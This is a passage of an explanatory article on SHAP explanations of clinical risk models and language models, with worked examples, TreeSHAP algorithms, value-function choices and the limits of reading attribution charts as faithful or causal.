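# What SHAP explanations of clinical risk models and language models show, and where they mislead

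## What a SHAP value is, and what a faithful explanation would have to show

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine learning model. It gives each input a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method and its name. The arithmetic comes from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share what its members earn together.

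Medical researchers use SHAP widely to explain clinical risk models. A clinical risk model takes facts from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns the probability of an event, for instance death in hospital. Many of these models are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. In a simple linear model, a reader can look up the weight on each input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations to be understood this way. Researchers therefore use methods that work out each input's contribution without tracing every operation in the model.

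The clinician sees a SHAP explanation as a bar chart. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying at 40%, while its average prediction over all patients is 17.5%. The chart starts at 17.5%. A bar for the patient's high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) adds 12.5 percentage points, a bar for low blood pressure adds 10, and the chart ends at 40%. A finding that lowered the predicted risk would have a bar pointing the other way. Whether the clinician can read the chart as a list of what is wrong with the patient, or of what to fix first, depends on what the 12.5 measures.

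### Sharing out a joint result

Chen and colleagues explain Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees and must decide how much of the full profit each person should receive. One way is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time and credit each with the rise in profit on arrival. That credit depends on the order, because someone whose skills duplicate a colleague's adds a lot by arriving first and little by arriving second. Shapley therefore averaged each person's credit over all possible orders. He later described the resulting value, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

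In symbols, let n be the number of players, S a coalition (any subset of them), and v(S) the result that the coalition S achieves. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

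The averaging matters a lot for real models. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* gives the example of a random forest (one kind of tree ensemble) that predicts survival on the Titanic. Across ten random orderings of the inputs, the contributions of one passenger's fare and travel class changed sign. A chart based on a single ordering could have shown first-class travel either raising or lowering his predicted chance of survival.

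### Inputs as players

Most models cannot run with half their inputs blank, whereas a company can open with half its staff absent and record its profit. Chen and colleagues point out that machine learning models are not coalitional games by default, so somebody has to define the game first.

Lundberg and Lee treat the model's inputs as the players in a game. A coalition S is a subset of the inputs whose actual values the calculation takes as known. Its result, v(S), is the model's expected output given those values, averaged over what the other inputs might have been. This is the average prediction when no inputs are known and the prediction for this patient when all of them are. A SHAP value is the Shapley value of one input in this game, and the SHAP values of all the inputs add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

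Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that apply Shapley's formula to models. They added the observation that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a constant plus one number for each input that is present. They then found that, among methods of that form, only Shapley values have certain desirable properties.

The numbers in the chart above come from a model small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, high lactate and low blood pressure. Each finding is present in half of patients, independently of the other. The predicted risk is 5% with neither finding, 15% with high lactate only, 10% with low blood pressure only and 40% with both. The four kinds of patient are therefore equally common, and the average prediction is (5 + 15 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 17.5%.

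Take the patient with both findings. If only the lactate is known, the pressure could be either, and the expected output is the mean of 15% and 40%, which is 27.5%. If only the pressure is known, it is the mean of 10% and 40%, which is 25%. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

- Lactate first: the output rises from 17.5 to 27.5, so lactate adds 10 points. Pressure then takes it from 27.5 to 40 and adds 12.5.
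- Pressure first: the output rises from 17.5 to 25, so pressure adds 7.5 points. Lactate then takes it from 25 to 40 and adds 15.

The SHAP value for lactate is the mean of 10 and 15, or 12.5 points. The value for pressure is the mean of 12.5 and 7.5, or 10 points. The two values sum to 22.5 points, the difference between 17.5% and 40%. The same steps give the values for the other patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of the lactate result | SHAP value of the blood pressure |
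|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 5% | −7.5 | −5 |
| High lactate only | 15% | +7.5 | −10 |
| Low pressure only | 10% | −12.5 | +5 |
| Both findings | 40% | +12.5 | +10 |

In this model, the SHAP value for low blood pressure varies from patient to patient. Its bar is twice as long in a patient who also has high lactate, because the two findings interact.

### The axioms and what each one rules out

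Averaging over orders is one of several rules that sound fair. Shapley listed conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only this one meets them all. Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the original list as three axioms, the first of which also covers players who contribute nothing. Writers on machine learning usually treat that case as a separate axiom and count four.

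Completeness (which economists call "efficiency" and Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy") requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average. This rules out the natural method of scoring each input by how much the expected output drops when that input alone is withheld. For the patient with both findings, that method gives lactate 15 points and pressure 12.5, a total of 27.5, but the prediction is only 22.5 points above the average.

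Symmetry requires equal attributions for two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition. Without it, one could credit the inputs in a fixed order, such as the order in which the laboratory returns them, and lactate would get 10 or 15 points depending only on its place in that order.

The null player axiom gives zero to an input that makes no difference to any coalition. Dividing the total equally among the inputs would satisfy the other three axioms but not this one. If the patient's record number were an input but had no effect on the model's output, an equal split would still give the record number a third of the 22.5 points.

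Additivity requires that if a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, an input's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in the two. The reason for requiring this is less obvious than for the other conditions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a rule that meets every condition except additivity. It gives nothing to inputs that never matter and splits the total equally among those that do. Suppose that, for some patient, one small model adds 20 points because of lactate alone and another adds 2 points because of pressure alone. The rule credits lactate with 20 points and pressure with 2 when applied to the models separately, but credits each with 11 when applied to their sum. Additivity forbids this discrepancy, which seems right for a model that really is a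 sum of parts, but the case for it is weaker for other models. Kumar and colleagues cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula by replacing additivity with consistency, which most people will find easier to accept. They build on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the input's attribution must not fall.

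Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to completeness itself, asking why importance should add up at all when inputs interact. They discuss an input's importance across a whole population, but the objection also applies to one patient's chart. Of the 35-point difference between the patient with both findings and one with neither, high lactate alone accounts for 10 points, low pressure alone accounts for 5, and the other 20 appear only when both are present. A chart with one bar per input can't show those 20 points separately, so the formula divides them between the lactate and pressure bars, which hides the interaction.

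### Unique, once someone has chosen the game

People who defend SHAP often rely on the uniqueness theorem. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's 1953 proof covered superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Sobolev states the theorem without that restriction. Risk models need the wider version, since even the patient above with only high lactate produces a game that is not superadditive.

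The theorem establishes that, for a given value function v, only one division satisfies the axioms. It does not determine which v to use, and neither does the model. Lundberg and Lee include this condition in their own statement of the result, which holds "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for the rule that turns a coalition into something the model can process. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

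In the small model, changing how withheld findings are filled in changes the SHAP values. Suppose a hospital wants to compare each patient with a healthy one, so it replaces a withheld finding with "absent" instead of averaging over all patients. Then v is 5% with nothing known, 15% with lactate, 10% with pressure and 40% with both. The formula is the same and all four axioms still hold, but the SHAP values become 20 points for lactate and 15 for pressure, where they were 12.5 and 10. The model and the patient have not changed, and neither chart contains an error. The original values add up to the difference between 40% and 17.5%, and the new ones add up to the difference between 40% and 5%.

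That choice shows up in the chart's starting point. A less visible choice arises when the inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in patients. The calculation can fill in withheld values with or without accounting for the correlation. In the small model the findings are independent, so both methods give the same answer.

### A SHAP value is not the effect of a change

If the patient with both findings had a normal lactate, the predicted risk would fall by 30 points, from 40% to the 10% the model gives for low pressure alone. The SHAP bar for lactate is only 12.5 points.

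The 30-point drop enters the calculation, but two rounds of averaging dilute it. When the pressure is already known, adding lactate raises the output from 25% to 40%. The 25% is an average over patients, half of whom have high lactate, so the step is 15 points rather than 30. When the pressure is not yet known, the step is only 10 points, and the SHAP value averages the two steps. Using a healthy patient as the comparison removes the averaging over patients but not the averaging over steps. The bar of 20 points is therefore the mean of the 30 points that lactate adds when pressure is low and the 10 that it adds when pressure is not low. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

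No other way of averaging would fix this if the bars must still add up to the prediction. This patient's risk is 40%. A normal lactate would lower it by 30 points, to 10%, and a normal blood pressure would lower it by 25 points, to 15%. The two effects sum to 55 points, which is more than the entire risk, so the bars cannot show both.

The difficulty nearly disappears in a linear model with independent inputs, where an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. That is exactly how far the output would move if the input went back to average. The difficulty comes from interactions and nonlinear effects, and hospitals buy tree ensembles largely because they capture both.

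### Five questions about one chart

Someone looking at the bar "high lactate, +12.5" might want to know any of the following.

1. **Division:** how does the gap between this prediction and the average divide up among the inputs?
2. **Reliance:** does the model use the lactate result, so that its output changes when the lactate changes and the other inputs stay fixed?
3. **Response:** how far, and in which direction, would the output move for a particular change in lactate?
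4. **Cause:** what is making the patient ill?
5. **Mechanism:** which steps of computation inside the model led from the inputs to 40%?

A SHAP value is defined to give one feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues phrase the underlying question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", that is, why this prediction and not the average one. They also point out that there may be no case whose prediction equals the average. In the small model, the average risk is 17.5%, but the only possible risks are 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%. A clinician who wonders why a patient's risk is 40% is probably comparing that patient with some other patient, not with a hypothetical one at 17.5%.

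A SHAP value gives partial evidence of whether a model relies on an input. In a linear model, a patient whose blood pressure is exactly average gets a bar of zero for blood pressure, however heavily the model weights it, so a missing bar does not show that the model ignores the input. A nonzero bar shows that the model uses the input only under some value functions. Under others, an input that the model never uses can get a bar because it is correlated with one that the model does use, as Kumar and colleagues explain.

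Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead readers about how the output would respond to a change in the input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. The average output is 0, so someone with x = 1, who scores 2, gets a SHAP value of +2. The score peaks at x = 1, so moving x in either direction would lower it, although the positive SHAP value might reasonably suggest to this person that a higher x would raise it.

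The question of cause is about the patient, and the model is only indirectly relevant. Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish an input's importance to a fitted model from its causal importance, which concerns what would have happened to a person had the input been different. High lactate, for example, may only be a sign of whatever is harming the patient. If so, a drug that cleared lactate would lower the model's output by 30 points but might leave the patient just as likely to die. One common version of SHAP is confusingly called "interventional". Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the number entered into the model, not what that number measures in the patient. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods yield associations, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

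SHAP values can't show which mechanism a model uses to compute its outputs. Two programs could reproduce the small model in different ways. One looks up each patient's risk in a table of the four possible values. The other starts at 5, adds 10 for high lactate and 5 for low pressure, and adds another 20 if both are present. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it depends only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so the two programs get identical charts, however precisely the SHAP values are computed.

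### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the field keeps confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. A bar for high lactate would be highly plausible to any intensive care doctor, even if the model ignored lactate.

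Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's "true reasoning process", and they concede that nobody has a settled account of what that is. Read strictly, the phrase means the model's mechanism. The two programs above show that SHAP cannot be faithful in that sense, but dismissing it for that reason seems too quick. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation correctly answers a stated question about the model. Given the value function, the bar of 12.5 points is perfectly faithful as an account of how the prediction is divided among the features, but it is wrong by 17.5 points if someone offers it as the effect of a normal lactate.

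The original evidence that SHAP gives good explanations mostly concerned plausibility. Lundberg and Lee told people recruited online about a sickness score that is 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms, and 52 others divided the winnings in a story about three men who are paid according to the best individual score among them. SHAP matched the most common answers much better than two rival methods did. The participants knew the rules and didn't have to guess how a black box worked, but their answers were views about fair credit. With a symptom-free person as the reference, SHAP gives fever and cough +1 each, which seems fair, yet curing only the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness,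 which is a reasonable criticism of this experiment.

Better decisions by users would not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a trial in which doctors made better decisions with SHAP charts would be good news for patients, but it could still leave open whether the charts described the model accurately.

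Tests of faithfulness therefore have to use the model itself, and the right test depends on the question. For reliance and response, one can change an input, hold the others fixed and watch the output. Erasure tests, for example, delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Claims about mechanism require examining the internal computation, and claims about cause require evidence from patients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, a recent thesis, describes all current tests of faithfulness to a model's reasoning as proxies, each with its own assumptions, and reports that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected something like this, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They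 propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models and inputs an explanation is accurate enough to use.

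## How SHAP values are computed for tree ensembles

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of splits. Each split compares one input with a threshold, and the result determines which of two branches the patient follows. The last branch ends in a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The small model of lactate and blood pressure can be written as a simple tree. The first split tests whether lactate is high, a second split on each branch tests whether blood pressure is low, and the four leaves hold 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%.

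A reader can follow the patient's path through a tree of that size, so it needs no chart. But clinical models often combine hundreds or thousands of trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the training cases and averages their outputs. A gradient-boosted model grows its trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. The patient ends at one leaf in each tree, and the prediction combines all of these leaves.

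### Too many coalitions

Shapley's formula requires a value for every coalition, and M inputs form 2^M coalitions. Twenty inputs form about a million coalitions, and the 79 inputs of the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) form about 6 × 10²³. Computing SHAP values is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method avoids this kind of growth for every model.

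General-purpose methods therefore estimate SHAP values from a random sample of coalitions or orders, so the estimates vary slightly each time the method runs. More samples reduce this variation but take longer. For a kidney disease model with 333 inputs, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that reasonably stable estimates for their experiments would need almost two days of processor time.

A programmer named Saabas had earlier proposed a shortcut for trees. It follows the patient's path and credits each split with the change in average output from one node to the next. This takes little computation, but it considers the inputs only in the order in which the tree splits on them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show how this can mislead, using two small trees for fever and cough. The first tree gives a score of 80 to patients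 with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, and it splits on fever first. If the four combinations are equally common, then for a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the average from 20 to 40 and cough raises it from 40 to 80, so cough gets 40 points. The second tree adds 10 points for cough and splits on cough first. Cough now raises the average from 25 to 50 and gets only 25 points, although it has a larger effect on the score than before. The SHAP value of cough correctly rises from 30 to 35.

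### Three ways to fill in a withheld input

Computing exact SHAP values still requires a value function, and three are in common use for trees. Here, f is the model, x is the patient's values, X is the values of a randomly drawn case, and S is the coalition of known inputs.

**Conditional** SHAP averages the model's output over cases that match the patient on the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

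**Interventional** SHAP keeps the patient's known values and takes all the others from background cases, whether or not those cases resemble the patient:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Path-dependent SHAP uses the tree's record of how many training cases took each branch. Its value function depends on the tree's splits as well as on f.

A model with two correlated inputs, findings L and B, illustrates the effect of this choice. The model predicts a risk of 30% if L is present and 10% if it is absent, and it ignores B. L and B are both present or both absent in 90% of patients. Each finding is present in half of patients, so the average prediction is 20%. The calculation for a patient with both findings is as follows.

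| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 20% | 20% |
| v with L known | 30% | 30% |
| v with B known | 20% | 28% |
| v with both known | 30% | 30% |
| SHAP value of L | 10 points | 6 points |
| SHAP value of B | 0 points | 4 points |

The two value functions differ only for the coalition that contains B alone. Among patients who have B, 90% also have L, so their average prediction is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28%. Conditional SHAP uses this average because knowing that a patient has B makes L more likely. Interventional SHAP fills in L from all patients, half of whom have it, so the average stays at 20%. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions match only when the inputs are independent.

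Interventional SHAP better shows which inputs this model relies on, since changing B never changes its output. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to detect whether a model uses a protected characteristic through inputs correlated with it. Conditional SHAP is much harder to compute, because few cases match a patient on many inputs at once. In their example, hardly anyone in a dataset will share a height of exactly 5.879 feet, so the analyst has to fit further models or decide which heights count as similar.

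Interventional SHAP is easy to estimate, but it runs the model on implausible patients. In the example, half of the made-up patients with B lack L, compared with a tenth of real patients with B. Lundberg and colleagues mention a less plausible combination, anaemia with a normal haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). The model's output for such a patient shows how the model behaves, but it may not matter to clinicians.

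Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to an input that appears in no split, as it does for B here, but neither version of TreeSHAP can.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The 2018 paper introduced the path-dependent version. To find v(S) for one tree, the calculation starts at the first split and applies two rules:

1. If the split uses a known input, follow the patient's branch.
2. If the split uses a withheld input, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of training cases at that split that took it.

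The coalition's value is the weighted average of the leaves the calculation reaches. In the lactate tree, suppose lactate is known and blood pressure is not. At the first split, the calculation follows the high-lactate branch. At the second split, which is on blood pressure, half of the training cases went each way, so the result is the mean of 15% and 40%, or 27.5%, as before.

Repeating this walk for every coalition would take time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree. The fast algorithm sends all the coalitions down the tree together. At a split on lactate, coalitions with lactate go down only the patient's branch, and those without it go down both branches with the training weights. The algorithm records what proportion of the coalitions reaches each branch instead of listing them. It keeps a separate tally for each coalition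 size because the weight in Shapley's formula depends on size.

At a leaf, the algorithm takes each input on the path in turn and works out how much of the leaf's value comes from coalitions with that input and how much from coalitions without it. The difference goes into the input's SHAP value. To do this, it has to remove the input's effect from the tallies, which takes a number of steps proportional to the depth of the tree, D. A path contains at most D different inputs, so each leaf costs about D² steps and the ensemble costs

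O(TLD²)

The running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and trees of depth 10, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ becomes 10². Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

The algorithm computes SHAP values for each tree separately and then adds them up. The additivity axiom permits this, and the fast calculation would not work without it. The axiom suits tree ensembles because their output is a sum of the trees' outputs, but the case for it is weak for some other models.

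Lundberg and colleagues present the walk down the tree as a way to compute conditional expectations, and many users take its results for conditional SHAP values. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, explain why they generally are not. At a split on a withheld input, the correct weight for each branch is its probability given everything known about the patient. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the share of training cases at that split that took the branch, as if the withheld input were independent of the known ones. In a tree for the L and B model with a single split, on L, half of the training cases went each way. TreeSHAP uses that half even when B is known to be present, although 90% of such patients have L. It therefore gives L 10 points and B none, while the conditional values are 6 and 4. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting a small model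 at each split to predict the branch from the known inputs, which requires more computation.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

The second version, which appeared in 2019, compares the patient with one background case at a time and averages the results over all of them. The 2019 paper gave the algorithm without a full proof. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) later supplied one.

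The proof treats each path from the first split to a leaf separately. It covers every hybrid that takes some inputs from the patient and the rest from the background case. If the patient and the background case would take the same branch at a split, it doesn't matter at that split which of them supplies the input. If they would take different branches, a hybrid stays on the path only if it takes that input from the one whose branch is on the path. So each path that a hybrid can follow to its leaf requires a certain set of *a* inputs from the patient and another set of *b* inputs from the background case.

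Suppose that the leaf's value is c. Each of the a inputs completes the required combination if it arrives when the other a − 1 are present and none of the b are. Its credit from this leaf is

c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

Each of the b inputs breaks the combination if it arrives just after all a are present, and its credit is

−c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Any other input gets nothing from this leaf. The exponential sum has shrunk to one term per input.

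We return to the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, and use a background patient with neither finding. The four leaves contribute the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Leaf | Lactate taken from | Pressure taken from | Credit to lactate | Credit to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | patient | patient | +20 | +20 |
| 15% | patient | background | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| 10% | background | patient | −5 | +5 |
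| 5% | background | background | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | +20 | +15 |

The totals are the 20 and 15 points from comparing this patient with a healthy one. If the background patient has only high lactate, the two patients differ only in blood pressure, so pressure gets the full 25-point difference. If the background patient has only low pressure, they differ only in lactate, which gets 30 points. If the background patient has both findings, both features get 0 points. The four kinds of background patient are equally common, so lactate averages (20 + 0 + 30 + 0) / 4 = 12.5 points and pressure averages (15 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 10, which are the original SHAP values.

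The algorithm can skip much of the tree. Where the patient and the background case take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they take different branches on a new input, it explores both. If the path already uses one of the two cases' values for that input, the algorithm follows that case's branch. With some further bookkeeping, it runs in O(TRL) time, where R is the number of background cases.

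Because the running time grows with R, the number of background cases, large background sets are slow to use, while small ones make the estimates less accurate. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 cases, and the software's documentation has recommended between 100 and 1,000. The choice of cases also determines the group each patient is compared with. Chen and colleagues point out that with older men as the background, the chart explains why one older man's risk differs from that of older men in general. Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not offer this choice, because its weights come from the training data.

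The standard SHAP software uses the interventional version by default when the user supplies a background dataset, so a clinical paper that reports only "TreeSHAP values" does not identify the value function.

### Two trees that compute the same function

Interventional SHAP depends only on the model's outputs and the background data, whereas path-dependent SHAP also depends on how the training algorithm happened to arrange the splits.

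For example, suppose a second tree for the L and B model splits on B first and then on L in both branches, with leaves of 30% and 10% as before. The output still depends only on L. Such redundant splits can arise in random forests, which usually choose each split from a random subset of the inputs, so L may not be available at the top. For the patient with both findings, knowing only B now leads to a branch where 90% of training cases have L, so the path-dependent value of the coalition containing only B is 28%. The SHAP values become 6 points for L and 4 for B, compared with 10 and 0 for the one-split tree. A forest made up equally of both trees would give 8 and 2, although all three models return the same prediction for every patient.

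Interventional TreeSHAP gives a SHAP value of zero to any input that never affects the model's output, even if the trees split on it. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is certain to do so only when no tree splits on the input.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, prove that a tree's arrangement can even change which input ranks as most important. Their example model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It returns 2.03 if X₂ is negative (34% of cases), 1 if X₂ is positive and X₁ is negative (27%), and 2 if both are positive (39%). Both inputs are negative in 33% of cases, so X₁ is negative in almost all the cases where X₂ is. Two trees represent this same model, one splitting on X₂ first and the other on X₁ first.

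Consider a case in the middle region, with a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 1.74, so the SHAP values must add up to −0.74. Their parameters give these values:

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

X₁ has the longer bar in the first tree and X₂ has the longer bar in the second, for every case in the region (27% of the data). Training would not reliably pick one of the trees, because Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the first split separates the data almost equally well in both. A larger training set would not remove the difference either, because the path-dependent values do not converge to the interventional or the conditional ones. The problem disappears only if the inputs are independent,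 in which case the path-dependent value function matches the interventional one.

This counterexample shows that a path-dependent chart depends on more than the model's function. It does not establish how often the order reverses in a real ensemble, where averaging over many trees may make reversals less common.

### Credit for inputs off the patient's path

Both versions of TreeSHAP can give credit to an input that played no part in the patient's prediction. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) object to this in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*. In their example, a tree splits first on x₁, then on x₂ if x₁ is low and on x₃ otherwise. At either second split, a low value leads to a leaf of −1 and a high value to +1.

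A patient with low x₁, low x₂ and high x₃ goes left twice and gets a prediction of −1 without reaching the split on x₃. But whenever a coalition leaves out x₁, the calculation also follows the right-hand branch, where x₃ affects the prediction. If each leaf holds a quarter of the training cases, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives −0.5 to x₁, −0.75 to x₂ and +0.25 to x₃. Interventional SHAP with the training cases as background also gives +0.25 to x₃.

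Campbell and colleagues argue that an explanation of one patient's prediction should assign zero to any input that the patient's path through the trees did not use. In a forest of 10,000 trees that predicted breast cancer survival from the activity of 12,770 genes, some genes were not on the patient's path in any tree. Their TreeSHAP values could still be as large as the average value across all genes.

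Their alternative, Eject, stops at the first split on a withheld input and returns the value that node would have had as a leaf, so the calculation never leaves the patient's path. For one patient in a boosted-tree model of the same disease, TreeSHAP singled out a gene to which Eject gave very little credit, and the two methods gave two other genes opposite signs. In these experiments and others on simulated and mortality data, the two versions of TreeSHAP differed much less from each other than either did from Eject.

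SHAP can give credit to features that are not on a patient's path through a tree. The defence is that SHAP values divide up the difference between that patient's prediction and other patients' predictions. Laberge and Pequignot describe the question as why a model assigns "a higher risk of stroke to person A compared to person B". Person B may well have taken the other branch, so features tested only on that branch can contribute to the difference.

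In the three-input tree, the patient and a second person with high x₁, the same low x₂, and low x₃ both get −1, but for different reasons. If the second person had the patient's x₃, the output would rise to +1. If they also had the patient's x₁, it would fall back to −1. Interventional SHAP assigns +1 to x₃ and −1 to x₁, which cancel. An explanation that left out x₃ would miss one of the two differences between these people that affect the model's output.

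This seems a good defence if the question is how to divide up the difference from the average, but not if the question is whether the model relies on an input for a particular patient. Changing x₃ while holding the patient's other inputs fixed would leave the output at −1, yet x₃ has a nonzero SHAP value. A nonzero interventional SHAP value therefore shows that the model uses the input for some cases, but not that it does so for this patient.

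Eject's running time grows exponentially with the number of different inputs on the path, although boosted trees are often shallow enough for this not to matter. Its results also depend on how the tree is built, as Filom and colleagues show. In the tree that splits on B before L, Eject stops at the first split when B is withheld and returns the average of 20%. For the patient with both findings, it gives L 1 point and B 9, even though the split on B, which lies on the patient's path, has no effect on the model's output.

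### Log-odds and probability

Many charts for boosted trees have an axis that runs from, say, −4 to +2, which cannot be a probability. These models usually add up their trees on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the total s into a probability only at the end:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

TreeSHAP relies on the model's output being a sum of trees, which is true of s but not of p. Campbell and colleagues, for instance, report SHAP values for s from their boosted mortality model. A random forest that averages the probabilities from its trees avoids this problem, so its chart can show percentage points directly.

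A bar of +1 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It raises a 1% risk to 2.7% and a 50% risk to 73%. A bar therefore has no fixed value in percentage points, because the change it makes depends on which bars are added before it.

The same calculation can even order the bars differently on each scale, as it does for the patient in the small model who has high lactate but not low blood pressure.

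| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 17.5% | −1.82 |
| SHAP value of lactate | +7.5 points | +0.68 |
| SHAP value of pressure | −10 points | −0.59 |
| This patient's output | 15% | −1.73 |

On the log-odds scale, lactate has the longer bar, and the patient is slightly above average instead of below it. This happens because the average log-odds, −1.82, converts to a probability of 13.9%, which is lower than the average probability of 15%. Both columns satisfy the axioms and describe the same model, but a clinician would draw opposite conclusions from the two charts about whether this patient's risk is above average.

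Lundberg and colleagues state that there is no simple way to adjust SHAP values exactly for a nonlinear conversion like this one. Their interventional algorithm can approximate the adjustment because it compares the patient with one background case at a time. For each comparison, it computes the log-odds attributions and scales them all by the same factor so that they add up to the difference in probability. For the patient with both findings and a background patient with neither, this gives 20.7 points to lactate and 14.3 to pressure, while the exact values are 20 and 15. The path-dependent version cannot use this method because it has no individual background cases.

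## What mathematics shows SHAP values cannot tell us

The examples so far show that a SHAP chart can mislead a reader about how a model would respond to a change, but each concerns only one small model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for many classes of model, no way of reading the chart, however careful, can reliably show how the model would respond.

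### Reading a chart as a hypothesis test

Their theorem concerns what happens to the output when one input changes slightly from the patient's value and the others stay fixed. It covers questions of response, such as whether raising the input would raise the output, and questions of reliance, such as whether the model reacts at all to something it should ignore, like a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis describes one behaviour near the patient, for instance that the output stays flat. The alternative describes another, for instance that it falls. The user looks at the SHAP values and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h, which may depend on those values in any way at all. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting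 it when the alternative is true. Both must hold for every model that fits the hypothesis, so each is a minimum (strictly, an infimum) over models:

specificity = min over null models of [1 − h(SHAP values)]

sensitivity = min over alternative models of h(SHAP values)

Someone who ignored the chart and rejected the null hypothesis 30% of the time would have a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. For any guesser of this kind, the two figures add up to 100%. The theorem states that nobody who relies on SHAP values alone can beat that total:

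specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Unless a user knows something more about the model, no rule for reading SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than guessing, though the user may still be right about many actual models. This standard judges a rule by its worst case, as ordinary significance tests do, where a 5% false-positive rate has to hold in every situation that the null hypothesis allows.

### The assumptions and the idea of the proof

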